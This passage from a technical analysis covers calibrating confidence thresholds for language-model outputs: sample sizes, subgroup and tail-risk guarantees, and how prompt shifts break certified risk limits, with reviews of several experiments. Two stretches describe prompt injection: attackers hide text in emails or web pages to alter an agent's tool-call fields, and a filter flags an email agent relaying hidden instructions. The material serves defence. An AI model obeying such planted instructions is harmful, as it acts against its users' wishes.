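Answers in Kotte's question-answering and multiple-choice tasks are either right or wrong, so an operator with those tasks would use the exact binomial bound, which is not among the three. Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which handles fractional losses and is never looser than Hoeffding's. Over five random splits of the data, 6 of the 479 results certified with this bound exceeded their target on test data, compared with 1 of 409 for betting. Both rates are far below the 10% that δ allows, which suggests that even the tighter bounds were conservative on these tasks.

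### The spread of true risk under an average guarantee

Conformal risk control may need fewer prompts because it limits only the average risk across calibration samples. For joint risk, we can calculate how far the risk from a single calibration may deviate from that average.

With 1,000 prompts and α = 5%, the rule allows 49 wrong answers, so the most lenient threshold that passes lies just above the 50th-highest score among the wrong answers. If there are no tied scores and the base risk is well above the target, the true joint risk at that threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 951. In general, the parameters are l and n + 1 − l, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. The error rate of ordinary conformal prediction follows the same distribution, which does not depend on the model or the score. Its mean is just under α and its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n).

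| Calibration prompts | Range of true joint risk in 95% of calibrations, α = 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 500 | 3.3% to 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

For every number of prompts in the table, the true risk exceeds 5% in a little under half of calibrations. Adding prompts mainly reduces how far it exceeds 5%. An operator who aims for 5% but can tolerate 6.4% may find 1,000 prompts adequate.

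The alternative is to allow fewer errors. If the operator stops at 38 wrong answers out of 1,000 prompts instead of 49, the chance that the true joint risk exceeds 5% falls below 5%. This provides the high-probability guarantee, but the stricter threshold may also withhold more right answers.

### Testing many thresholds

Testing more candidate thresholds with a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum sample size slowly. At α = 5% and δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 error-free answers for one candidate, 117 for 20 and 149 for 100. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase.

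For joint risk, the operator can take the most lenient threshold that passes, with no correction and no stopping rule. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, prove this for any loss that can only rise as the threshold relaxes. Consider the point where the true risk first exceeds α. This point is fixed before anyone draws the sample. If the chosen threshold is unsafe, it is at least as lenient as that point, so the sample contains at least as many errors at the chosen threshold as at the fixed point. The fixed point would therefore have passed as well. A false pass anywhere implies a false pass in that one test, which has a probability of at most δ. (When the true risk is exactly α at the fixed point, the same argument works for points just beyond it.)

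The argument fails for selective risk, which is not monotone. With 1,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues' method has little room to search for a more lenient threshold near one already certified as safe. How far it can search depends on the safe threshold's margin, the amount by which the method's average score per prompt falls below zero (168/10,000, or 1.68%, in the running example). If the operator knew that margin exactly, the tighter of the method's two certificates would let the search add at most 17 answers to the 860 or so that the system already gives. A system that answers few prompts has a small margin however accurate it is, so the search is even more limited.

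### Subgroups

Separate guarantees for subgroups require far more answers. Suppose an operator wants ten groups to meet a 5% target simultaneously with δ = 5%. Each group's test runs at δ/10 and requires 104 error-free answers, so the total is at least 1,040 instead of 59. Most of the increase comes from each group needing its own sample, since dividing δ by ten accounts for only 45 of each group's 104 answers. If one group supplies 2% of the answers, a random sample must contain about 5,200 answers to include 104 from that group. Sampling the group deliberately requires far fewer.

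Salem and colleagues tested the correction on science questions with the small model Qwen3-4B, using a hierarchy of five groups that included the whole population and a science group identical to it. The system answered 47.8% of questions with the correction and 58.4% without it, and neither version exceeded the 10% target in any of 500 trials. The correction matters more as the number of groups grows. On a harder benchmark with 57 subjects, removing it raised the share of trials above the target from 0.6% to 14.0%, although the model answered almost no questions in either case.

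They tested only groups with at least 30 calibration prompts. At α = 10% and δ = 5%, 29 error-free answers are enough to pass a single test. If δ is split equally among five groups, each needs 44, so a group with 30 to 43 prompts cannot pass. Testing such a group still makes every other test stricter. An operator should compare each group's size with the corrected minimum before deciding which groups to test.

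Rahman and colleagues encountered this limit with AI agents, which act by filling in fields for software tools, such as the amount and account in a payment call. An attacker can hide text in an email or a web page to change a field against the user's wishes. The loss is 1 when a detector lets such a change through. They gave each kind of field its own threshold because an average over all fields can obscure failures in the important ones. On one benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, a single threshold kept the overall rate at 2.9%, well within its 10% target, but let through every attacked field that specified where an action should go.

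Those destination fields had between 145 and 531 calibration examples per model, and the target was 1%. Conformal risk control needs at least 99 examples at that target, so its average guarantee was available for all six models. A high-probability guarantee at δ = 5% needs at least 299, so it was unavailable for any model near the bottom of that range.

Credential fields, such as passwords, were much rarer. Each random split contained between 0 and 22 of them per model, too few for even the average guarantee at 1%. Combining all six models gave about 91, which could support a target no lower than about 3%. The team therefore pooled credentials with two other high-risk field types and certified the pool at 1%. No credential field was violated in the tests, but the certificate covers only the pool's average. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a fifth of them could be violated without breaking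 the 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and describe credentials as controlled in their tests rather than certified.

They also counted every field as a separate draw, though one task can contain several related fields. When this happens often, they recommend using one field or one loss per task. Clustering of any kind raises the required number roughly in proportion to the design effect.

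### Worst cases instead of averages

Some operators care more about the worst outcomes than the average loss. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 5% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. Estimating CVaR takes much more data than estimating the average loss, because most of the sample provides little information about the worst outcomes.

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and 1% are wrong. The errors then make up a fifth of the worst 5% of answers, so the CVaR, which is the average loss over that 5%, is 20%. Limiting the CVaR to 20% therefore means limiting the ordinary error rate to 1%, which requires 299 error-free answers at δ = 5%. Limiting the ordinary error rate to 20% would require only 14. When losses can be fractional, a CVaR estimate from 1,000 answers depends mainly on the worst 50.

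### Experiments with different sample sizes

Bista and colleagues varied the number of legitimate emails used to calibrate their BERT phishing filter at a 1% target for false alarms. They measured the false-alarm rate and recall, the share of malicious emails caught, over repeated draws:

| Calibration emails | False alarms (mean ± standard deviation) | Recall (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
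| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |

The mean false-alarm rate hardly changes with sample size, but its spread across calibrations shrinks as the sample grows, which is what the Beta distribution predicts for an average guarantee. With 100 emails, the filter can flag only messages that score higher than all 100, and in theory the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% in 37% of calibrations and 2% in 13% of them.

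All the draws came from the same 2,000 emails, so any peculiarity of that collection affects every mean. Draws of 1,000 also overlap heavily, so the true spread at that size is probably somewhat wider than the table suggests. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having people review everything until then. This seems sensible for a 1% target, which allows about nine false alarms in 1,000 calibration emails, enough that the threshold no longer depends on one or two unusual messages.

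With a high-probability rule, a small calibration sample mainly reduces the number of questions the system answers. Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on different numbers of science questions with α = 10% and δ = 5%. With 25 questions, fewer than the minimum of 29, the system answered nothing. It answered 27.7% of test questions with 50 calibration questions, 55.9% with 100, 68.2% with 250 and 70.4% with 500. Most of the benefit came from the first 250. A stricter target would require more calibration questions to reach the same answer rates, since a 1% target needs 299 error-free answers before the system can answer anything.

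### A failure rate above δ

One result from Salem and colleagues seems to contradict the theory. They calibrated a single threshold for Qwen3-4B on about 586 science questions, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. The risk on the test questions exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 trials, more than twice what δ allows. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B were 9.0% and 9.4%.

They call this expected behaviour and attribute it to the small calibration set, which makes the Clopper–Pearson bound loose. That explanation doesn't work because, for a threshold fixed in advance, the bound is valid at any sample size, and a loose bound makes the test stricter, which should produce fewer failures.

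Noise in the test set better explains the violations. Each trial split 1,172 questions at random into two halves, calibrated the threshold on one half, and counted a violation if the error rate on the other exceeded 10%. That error rate is an estimate from about 500 answers, so it varies between trials. The baseline threshold, chosen without using any labels, had an average risk of 8.7% but still exceeded 10% in 14.2% of trials.

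Splitting one fixed pool makes the problem worse, because a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more for the test half. Suppose that at some threshold the system answers 1,000 questions in the pool and gets 89 wrong (8.9%). If the answers divide evenly, the threshold passes when the calibration half contains at most 38 errors out of 500. The test half then contains at least 51, which exceeds the 10% target. Every pass at this threshold therefore counts as a violation, even though the risk over the whole pool is below the target. This would happen in about 9% of splits.

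The selection rule may increase the rate because it takes the most lenient passing threshold without stopping at the first failure. This gives extra chances for a threshold to pass by luck, and δ does not account for them.

The results don't show how much each of the two causes contributed. Halving δ to 2.5% lowered the violation rate to 5.4%, but a stricter test would reduce violations from either cause. It would help to measure the risk of each chosen threshold on the whole pool instead of the test half, which removes most of the test noise, and to repeat the trials with a scan that stops at the first failure. Until someone does this, the 11% violation rate is weak evidence that the guarantee failed. An operator who checks a certified threshold on a few hundred held-out prompts should expect some false alarms of the same kind.

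## How a change in prompts changes the risk

The certified threshold of 0.80 in the running example depends on a mix of 90% routine and 10% unusual prompts. Suppose new customers arrive and the mix becomes 50/50, while the model, the template and the threshold stay the same. For each kind of prompt, the system answers and errs at the same rates as before. Out of 10,000 prompts, the 5,000 routine ones now produce 4,500 answers with 90 errors, and the 5,000 unusual ones produce 2,500 answers with 500 errors.

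Joint risk has risen from 2.6% to 5.9% and selective risk from 3.0% to 8.4%, so the system misses its 5% target on selective risk by a wide margin. The model is no worse at either kind of prompt. Other mixes give:

| Unusual prompts | Answer rate | Joint risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 86% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 80% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
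| 100% | 50% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Selective risk passes 5% when unusual prompts reach about 26% of traffic, and joint risk passes it at 39%. A larger calibration set drawn from the old mix of prompts would not have helped, because it would only have measured the old risk more precisely.

### The largest possible rise

The total variation distance between two populations of prompts is the share of one that we would have to replace to turn it into the other. We calculate it by adding up the absolute differences between the two populations' shares of each kind of prompt and halving the total. Here that gives (|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|)/2 = 0.4.

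This distance limits how far joint risk can rise. Write p(x) and q(x) for the shares of prompt x in the old and new populations, and ℓ(x) for the expected loss on that prompt at the threshold in use. Then

new risk − old risk = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ℓ(x).

Only prompts that have become more common make a positive contribution to the sum. No loss exceeds 1, so their total contribution is at most the sum of q(x) − p(x) over those prompts, which is the total variation distance, d. Therefore

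new joint risk ≤ old joint risk + d.

In the example, the bound on the joint risk is 2.6% + 40% = 42.6%, while the true risk is 5.9%. The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case, in which the 40% of traffic that changed went from prompts the system never got wrong to prompts it always gets wrong. The expected loss is actually 1.8% on a routine prompt and 10% on an unusual one, so the joint risk rises by 0.4 × (10% − 1.8%), or about 3.3 percentage points.

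Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove more generally that the average of any quantity between A and B can differ between two populations by at most (B − A) × d. With limits of 1.8% and 10%, this gives exactly 3.3 points. An operator who knows that no kind of prompt has an expected loss above 10% can therefore use a much tighter bound, but learning this requires labels for every kind.

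The distance between two populations of prompts is also hard to measure. Most prompts are unique, so two samples from the same population may share almost no text. An operator can instead compare summaries, such as topics or scores, but two populations can match on a summary and differ in other ways. The true distance between the summaries is never larger than the distance between the populations, so a small distance between summaries does not show that the risk is still controlled.

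A change in prompts can break a limit on CVaR, the average loss over the worst outcomes, more easily than a limit on the ordinary average. If 1% of prompts are replaced by prompts with the maximum loss, the ordinary average rises by at most 1 percentage point, but CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes can rise by up to 20 points. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set thresholds on a toxicity score to control this kind of tail average. They warn that their guarantee covers only prompts distributed like the calibration data.

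### Comparing errors instead of prompts

Total variation counts every difference between two populations, even differences that don't affect errors. Chen and Li give a tighter bound that counts only wrong answers and the scores they receive.

Each prompt that the model gets wrong has a critical threshold, which is the score of the wrong answer. A threshold stricter than this withholds the answer, and a more lenient one releases it. A prompt that the model gets right has no critical threshold, because no setting turns it into an error. Joint risk at any threshold is therefore the share of prompts whose critical threshold is stricter than the one in use. (Chen and Li score uncertainty rather than confidence, so the direction is reversed in their paper.)

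Their distance, d_W, is the largest amount by which joint risk in deployment exceeds joint risk in the calibration population at any single threshold. Whichever threshold calibration selects, its joint risk rises by at most d_W. If the operator used conformal risk control with target α, then averaging over calibration samples gives

expected joint risk in deployment ≤ α + d_W.

Suppose the model in the running example gets 5% of routine prompts and 35% of unusual ones wrong when there is no threshold. When the mix changes to 50/50, joint risk rises by 3.3 points at a threshold of 0.80 and by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points with no threshold. If the difference grows steadily as the threshold is lowered from 0.80, d_W is 12 points. A threshold calibrated to an average joint risk of 5% then has an expected joint risk of at most 17% on the new mix, compared with 45% under the total variation bound.

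The distance d_W is one-sided, so it is zero if the new prompts produce fewer errors at every threshold, even if the two populations have no prompts in common. With no prompts in common, total variation would be 1, its highest value, and a bound based on it would be useless.

Calculating d_W requires knowing which answers are wrong in deployment. Unlabelled scores are not enough, because two populations can have identical scores and very different error rates. Estimating d_W also takes many labels. With 1,000 labelled deployment prompts, a standard margin for estimating joint risk at every threshold at once is about 3.9 percentage points at a 5% failure probability, before allowing for error in the calibration sample. An operator with that many labels from the new population would do better to use them to choose a new threshold. The bound is more useful for explaining why some large changes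 in prompts do little harm.

### Calibration prompts from different periods

Calibration prompts often come from several months of traffic, and the recent ones may resemble deployment more closely than the old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a bound that accounts for this in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. Their bound is for conformal prediction, which returns a set or range of possible answers and controls how often it misses the true one. Farinhas and colleagues extend the bound to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold tightens, including joint risk.

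The operator gives each calibration prompt a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for prompts that they expect to resemble deployment. The weights replace simple counts in the conformal risk control rule, and the imaginary worst-case prompt has a weight of 1. The guarantee becomes

expected joint risk ≤ α + (Σ wᵢdᵢ)/(1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping calibration prompt i with the new prompt changes the distribution of the whole sequence of labelled prompts, in total variation distance. If the prompts are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds whatever the weights. The extra term is a weighted average of these distances, so a calibration prompt from a very different population adds little to it if its weight is small.

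For independent prompts, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the population that prompt i came from and the new one. In the running example, suppose 600 of the 1,000 calibration prompts came from the old 90/10 mix and 400 from the new one. Then dᵢ is at most 0.64 for the old prompts and zero for the new ones. With equal weights, the extra term is at most 600 × 0.64/1,001, or 38 percentage points. Giving each old prompt a weight of 0.1 lowers this bound to 60 × 0.64/461, or 8 points, but also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 520. Dropping the old prompts would remove the extra term and leave 400 prompts.

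If all 1,000 prompts came from the old mix, the weighted bound would add as much as 64 points, while the simpler one adds 40. The swap affects two places in the sequence, so the distance can be almost twice as large. The weighted bound is therefore worth using only when some calibration prompts are closer to deployment than others.

Suppose the prompt population drifts gradually, moving by at most 0.0001 in total variation with each new prompt. With 1,000 equally weighted prompts, the extra term in the risk bound can reach about 10 percentage points. If each prompt instead has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, Barber and colleagues show that the extra term is at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 points. This weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 200. Even 2 points is serious for an operator with a 1% target, because the bound would then allow a risk of 3%.

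The bound holds in this form only if the operator fixes the weights in advance. If the weights depend on the prompts, the operator has to recalculate the distances conditional on those weights. A different method weights each prompt by how much more common it is in deployment than in calibration, which requires an estimate of that ratio.

The distances are usually unknown, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge, so the operator can seldom calculate the extra term. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the change is often enough to choose sensible weights. They add that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell beforehand whether the actual risk will be above or below the target.

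Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, express the bound partly in terms an operator can measure. They define a violation as a response whose risk score, revealed afterwards, exceeds the limit set for that prompt. They assume that prompts with similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) have similar distributions of risk scores. At a fixed target, the extra chance of a violation is then at most 2ΛD, where D is the weighted average distance between the embeddings of past prompts and the current one. The operator can calculate D from the prompts alone. But Λ, which measures how quickly the distribution of risk changes with that distance, is unknown, and their method does not estimate it. They therefore describe the result as showing how the extra chance of a violation scales, not as a certificate.

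### Selective risk

None of these bounds applies directly to selective risk, because a change in prompts also changes the answer rate. In the running example, unusual prompts rise from 10% to 50% of traffic, but from 6% to 36% of answers. Selective risk is an average over answers, so it depends on the shares of answers rather than the shares of traffic.

Joint and selective risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose the system answered only 5% of unusual prompts instead of half of them, and still got 20% of those answers wrong. It would make 172 errors in 8,150 answers under the 90/10 mix and 140 errors in 4,750 answers under the 50/50 mix. Changing from the 90/10 mix to the 50/50 mix would therefore lower joint risk from 1.7% to 1.4% but raise selective risk from 2.1% to 2.9%.

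A bound for selective risk follows from the earlier test by Wang, Ye and colleagues, which scores each outcome and checks whether the average is at most zero. With any level a in place of α, the scores span a range of 1, so a change in prompts can raise the average by at most d. Solving for a gives

new selective risk ≤ old selective risk + d/(old answer rate),

provided the system still answers some prompts. In the example, this allows 3.0% + 0.4/0.86, or about 50%, where the true figure is 8.4%.

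Dividing by the answer rate makes selective risk more sensitive to a change in prompts when a system answers rarely. Suppose 2% of traffic changes. If a system has a selective risk of 3% and answers 86% of prompts, its selective risk can rise to at most 5.3%. If it answers only 10%, the limit is 23%, because a few confident errors make up a large share of its answers.

### Four kinds of change

The right response to a change depends on which part of the guarantee it breaks.

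| Change | What stays the same | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A new mix of kinds already sampled | The expected loss on any given prompt | The proportions used in the average |
| Kinds never sampled | The expected loss on the old kinds | The evidence, which covers none of the new kinds |
| A new template, system prompt or model version | Often, what users ask for | The scores and labels, which belong to the old system |
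| Users who adapt to the threshold | The system's behaviour on any given prompt | The assumption that the threshold does not affect which prompts arrive |

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes differently because it studies models that choose from a fixed list of options. It separates new subjects and phrasing, changes in how often each option is correct, requests that no option covers, and changes to the list. Reordering the options is similar to changing the template, since the task is the same but the scores may differ. If the list no longer contains the correct option, every answer is wrong, so selective risk is 100% at any threshold that lets an answer through.

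In the running example, the proportions of the different kinds of prompt change. If the prompts within each kind stay the same, statisticians call this covariate shift, and the operator can reweight the old labels as long as they can estimate the new proportions.

Weighting cannot correct for kinds of prompt that were never sampled, so the operator can only assume the worst about them, which is tolerable if they are rare. In the running example, suppose some traffic is of a new kind, the rest keeps the 90/10 mix, and the system answers every new prompt wrongly. Selective risk then reaches 5% once the new kind makes up 1.7% of traffic. The threshold protects users from wrong answers to unfamiliar prompts only if the model gives those prompts low scores.

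Changing the template or model can invalidate a threshold even if every answer stays the same. Suppose rewording the template raises every score by 0.10 but changes no answers. The threshold of 0.80 now admits what 0.70 admitted before, and 0.70 failed its test in the earlier scan.

In practice, the answers will probably change as well. Because a prompt includes its template, changing the template makes every new prompt differ from every old one. The total variation distance between the two populations is then 1, and the bound allows any risk. The actual risk may have barely changed, but the operator needs new labels to find out.

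A new setting can also change which outputs count as harmful, so the same text can have a different loss. Chen, Shen and colleagues give the example of a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85, which could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

Ordinary users, as well as attackers, can change the risk by rewording prompts that the system declined to answer. In the running example, the system abstains on 1,400 of every 10,000 prompts. Suppose users reword each of those prompts once, and the system answers half of the new versions and gets 30% of those answers wrong. That adds 700 answers and 210 errors, which raises selective risk from 3.0% to 5.1% even though users are still asking for the same information.

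If users react to the threshold, the new prompt depends on the calibration sample used to set that threshold. The proof of conformal risk control then fails, because it requires the new prompt to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts. A stricter threshold could make the model abstain more often and so lead users to reword more prompts, which means the operator cannot work out the risk at that threshold from the old prompts alone. Some methods that update the threshold after each outcome control the long-run average loss for any sequence of prompts, including one that responds to the threshold.

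### When the prompts become easier

A change can also lower the risk. No safety target is then at stake, but the system withholds answers it could have given.

Suppose the operator calibrates on the 50/50 mix and chooses a stricter threshold. At this setting, the system answers 80% of routine prompts and gets 1% of those answers wrong, and it answers 20% of unusual prompts and gets 12% of those wrong. On the 50/50 mix, selective risk is 160 in 5,000, or 3.2%. Traffic then returns to the 90/10 mix, where the two thresholds compare as follows:

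| Threshold | Answers per 10,000 prompts | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold, set on 50/50 | 7,400 | 96 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 8,600 | 262 | 3.0% |

Both thresholds meet the 5% target, but the stricter one withholds 1,034 more correct answers. If people handle every abstention, they receive 2,600 prompts under the stricter threshold instead of 1,400. The operator may not notice that the threshold is stricter than necessary, because the error rate is low and the answer rate has risen from 50% to 74% since calibration.

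### What the certificate still covers

The original certificate remains true after the mix changes. The threshold of 0.80 still has a selective risk below 5% on the 90/10 mix, so the certificate applies again if that mix returns. The certificate alone gives no information about the risk on a different mix.

After the operator changes the model or template, the certificate applies to a system that is no longer in use, so it would become relevant again only if they restored the old version.

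Saeed and colleagues define selective risk separately for each population of prompts and certify a separate threshold for each population they have labelled data from. For changes they have not sampled, they say no such guarantee is possible and report how often the system missed its target in tests.

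## Measured losses of control when prompts change

The bounds in the previous section limit how far the risk can rise when prompts change, but they are usually too loose to predict the actual increase. Researchers can measure it directly by calibrating a threshold on one set of prompts and then recording the risk at the same threshold on another set.

A change of prompts is the main cause of a missed target only if the threshold met the target before the change and a threshold calibrated on the new prompts would also meet it. Some of the most dramatic published failures fail at least one of these conditions.

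### Templates

Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B, with a 10% target for selective risk, on their multiple-choice science questions in a default template that includes a few worked examples. They then kept the threshold and put the questions into two other templates, one in formal academic phrasing and one with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Template | Threshold | Answer rate | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
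|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 86.9% | 7.3% | 63 |
| Formal | Default | 90.0% | 7.8% | 70 |
| Reasoning | Default | 67.4% | 20.3% | 137 |
| Reasoning | Recalibrated | 36.0% | 6.7% | 24 |

The last column is the answer rate multiplied by the selective risk. The formal template caused no measurable loss of control. Recalibrating on it gave exactly the same figures as keeping the old threshold, and a difference of half a percentage point is within the noise for a pool of 1,172 questions. With the reasoning template, the risk was twice the permitted level.

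Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to higher entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability more widely when told to reason, which they say made the old threshold too lenient. But if the model had given the same answers with less confidence, a fixed threshold would only have withheld more of them. Wrong answers could not have risen above 63 per 1,000, yet they rose to 137. The answer rate did fall, as expected with higher uncertainty, but something else must have produced the extra errors.

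The most likely cause is that the model chose the wrong option more often with the reasoning template. On the default template, Qwen3-4B gets about 126 of every 1,000 questions wrong when it answers all of them. If the reasoning template had changed no answers, the threshold would have had to let through all of those errors and withhold about 326 correct answers, which would not happen with any plausible score. If the withheld answers were at least as error-prone as the released ones, the base risk on the reasoning template was 20% or more.

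It is odd that asking a model to reason would make it less accurate, but the timing of the measurement may explain this. If the software reads the option probabilities before the model has written any reasoning, it records a guess made partway through the task. Comparing accuracy across the three templates, with the probabilities read both before and after the reasoning, would test this explanation.

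Recalibration brought the risk back below 10%, but the system then gave 336 correct answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 806 on the default template. An operator would do better to go back to the default template, where the original threshold still works.

In the same paper, Salem and colleagues report that risk control is robust to quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. They recalibrated at each precision, so the result doesn't show that a threshold set at one precision still controls risk at another. The risk stayed below 10% throughout, while the answer rate for Gemma-3-4B fell from 29.4% at 16 bits to 5.8% at 4 bits. Salem and colleagues advise recalibrating whenever the precision changes.

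### The mix of difficulty

In another experiment, Salem and colleagues kept the template and changed the proportions of easy and hard questions. They sorted the science questions into thirds by the model's own confidence and calibrated on equal shares of each. The test set was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. To check whether the result depended on that definition of difficulty, they repeated the test with thirds defined by a different model's confidence. Each figure below comes from 500 random splits:

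| Model | Average risk, same mix | Average risk, harder mix | Trials above 10%, same mix | Trials above 10%, harder mix | Trials above 10%, harder mix by another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 9.9% | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 8.6% | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 9% | 15% | 39% |

The paper overstates the 47% by calling it a catastrophic failure. Qwen's risk averaged 7.0% after calibration, and the harder mix raised that average to 9.9%, just inside the 10% target, so the risk exceeded the target in about half the trials. With the unchanged mix, it already did so in 9% to 11% of trials, partly because of noise in the test half. The increase is still large, and it came from replacing about 17% of the questions. The bound for selective risk would have allowed Qwen's risk to reach about 27%.

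The second definition of difficulty matters because the first is partly circular. When "hard" means "low confidence", a confidence threshold already withholds answers to many of the hard questions. Gemma answered only 29% of questions on the original mix, nearly all from its most confident third. Replacing easy questions with hard ones therefore mostly made it abstain more, and its average risk did not rise. Its few extra violations may have occurred because risk measured on fewer answers is noisier. Qwen answered 85% of questions, including roughly half of the hard third, so it was more exposed to the change in mix.

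When Qwen's confidence was used to define difficulty, Gemma's violations rose to 39%. Gemma evidently gave wrong answers with high confidence to some questions on which Qwen had low confidence. A threshold can compensate for extra difficulty only if the score reflects it. This definition of difficulty still relies on a model's confidence, as Salem and colleagues acknowledge, and human ratings might give different numbers.

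In a more extreme version of the test, the team calibrated Qwen on the easy third of the questions and tested it on the hard third. When difficulty was defined by Qwen's own confidence, the system answered no hard questions and so made no errors. It did answer some when difficulty was defined by another model, and 23.3% of those answers were wrong. With a threshold calibrated on the hard third, the system answered none of the easy questions, although Qwen gets fewer than 1% of those wrong.

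Separate thresholds for each difficulty group reduced violations on the harder mix to zero for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma. With the other model's definition of difficulty, the figures were 2%, 2% and 7%. But separate thresholds also make a system answer less often, which may explain most of the benefit. Salem and colleagues tested this for their hierarchical method by comparing it with a single threshold strict enough to give the same answer rate. On the harder mix, the worst group exceeded 10% in the same share of trials under both methods for Qwen (1.0%) and Llama (1.4%). The hierarchical method was somewhat safer with Gemma, at 5.4% against 8.6% for the single threshold.

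A single strict threshold would thus have protected the groups almost as well, but it is hard to know how strict to make it. The team took the answer rate from the hierarchical method's test results, and an operator who used only a single threshold would not have those results.

### A different dataset

Kotte reports the broadest failure. He calibrated thresholds on one public dataset and applied them to another, with a target of 10%. Twelve of the sixteen transfers involved marking names in text and went from news articles to social media or Wikipedia. The other four went from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google.

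| Transfer | Models | Base risk on the new dataset | Risk among released outputs | Transfers that broke the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media | 6 | 40% to 53% | 0% to 67% | 5 |
| News to Wikipedia | 6 | 43% to 63% | 0% to 100% | 5 |
| Trivia to Google questions | 4 | 75% to 84% | 39% to 56% | 4 |

Fourteen of the sixteen cases missed the target, and in the other two the system released almost nothing. There were also fourteen failures when the threshold adapted as outcomes arrived.

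These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of changing datasets, because all sixteen transfers had a base risk far above 10%. By the abstention floor, even a perfect score would have had to withhold between 33% and 82% of outputs, and the actual scores were much worse. In Kotte's original run, calibrating directly on each of the three new datasets at a 10% target released nothing for four of the five models tested. The fifth, Ministral-8B, released some outputs and exceeded the target on all three datasets.

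Control was also doubtful before the transfers. Eleven of the sixteen involved Qwen models, whose base risk was 24% to 42% on the news articles and 27% to 55% on the trivia questions. Kotte's comparison of model sizes lists no certified threshold at 10% risk for any of these models on either dataset. His results by risk target include a few thresholds that met the 10% target for them, but each withheld at least 93% of outputs.

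In the experiment, frozen thresholds that had stopped working kept releasing outputs with no sign of trouble. In four of the twelve name-marking transfers, the released outputs had a higher risk than the full set, so using no threshold would have given a lower risk. The trivia thresholds still reduced the risk by 28 to 40 percentage points from the base level, but the remaining risk was about four to six times the target.

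Kotte also tested two milder changes. In the first, he split each dataset in its original order, which for the news articles follows publication date, and 15 of 25 cases missed the target. Some of those failures may be unrelated to time, since Ministral-8B also missed many targets on random splits in the same run. In the second, he oversampled examples with above-median risk. The share of cases that missed the target rose from 8% with no oversampling to 56% when he sampled those examples three times as often. Because the test includes a baseline without oversampling, the increase measures the effect of the change. However, he selected examples by their outcome, so the new set could contain much the same kinds of prompts as before, with a higher error rate on each kind.

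Salem and colleagues ran two dataset transfers of their own, also at 10%. With a threshold calibrated on the harder MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the science questions, compared with 70.4% after calibration on 500 science questions.

For Qwen and Gemma, the MMLU-Pro threshold released no answers to the science questions. The paper takes this as a sign of a larger shift in scores, but neither model had a useful certified threshold even on MMLU-Pro. In the paper's other transfer, from Google questions to trivia, the system answered nothing under any strategy, including one that calibrated only on labelled trivia questions. The paper concludes that the two datasets are incompatible for transfer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because calibrating only on trivia questions involves no transfer.

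### New requests for a harm filter

The experiments described so far used question answering or name marking, mostly with small open-weight models. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a filter on replies from two newer models accessed through an API, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. The filter, DonkeyRail, compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent has retrieved. It raises an alarm when the wording overlaps heavily, which may mean the agent is passing on a hidden instruction. Some legitimate requests, such as "quote this message", produce the same overlap.

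Xiao wanted fewer than 2% of legitimate replies to set off the alarm. For each model he collected 192 replies to harmless requests, divided equally between acknowledging a message, quoting it, paraphrasing it and reusing it as a template. He set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allows at most three alarms. Neither model's calibration replies set off any, which implies that the four highest scores were tied. He then tested 192 new replies per model on the same four tasks, with new request wordings and new formats for the retrieved records:

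| Model | False alarms in calibration | False alarms on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |

This result passes the first check because the filter met its target before the change. The wordings and record formats changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. An earlier run used the same wordings for the calibration and test requests and produced no false alarms in the test.

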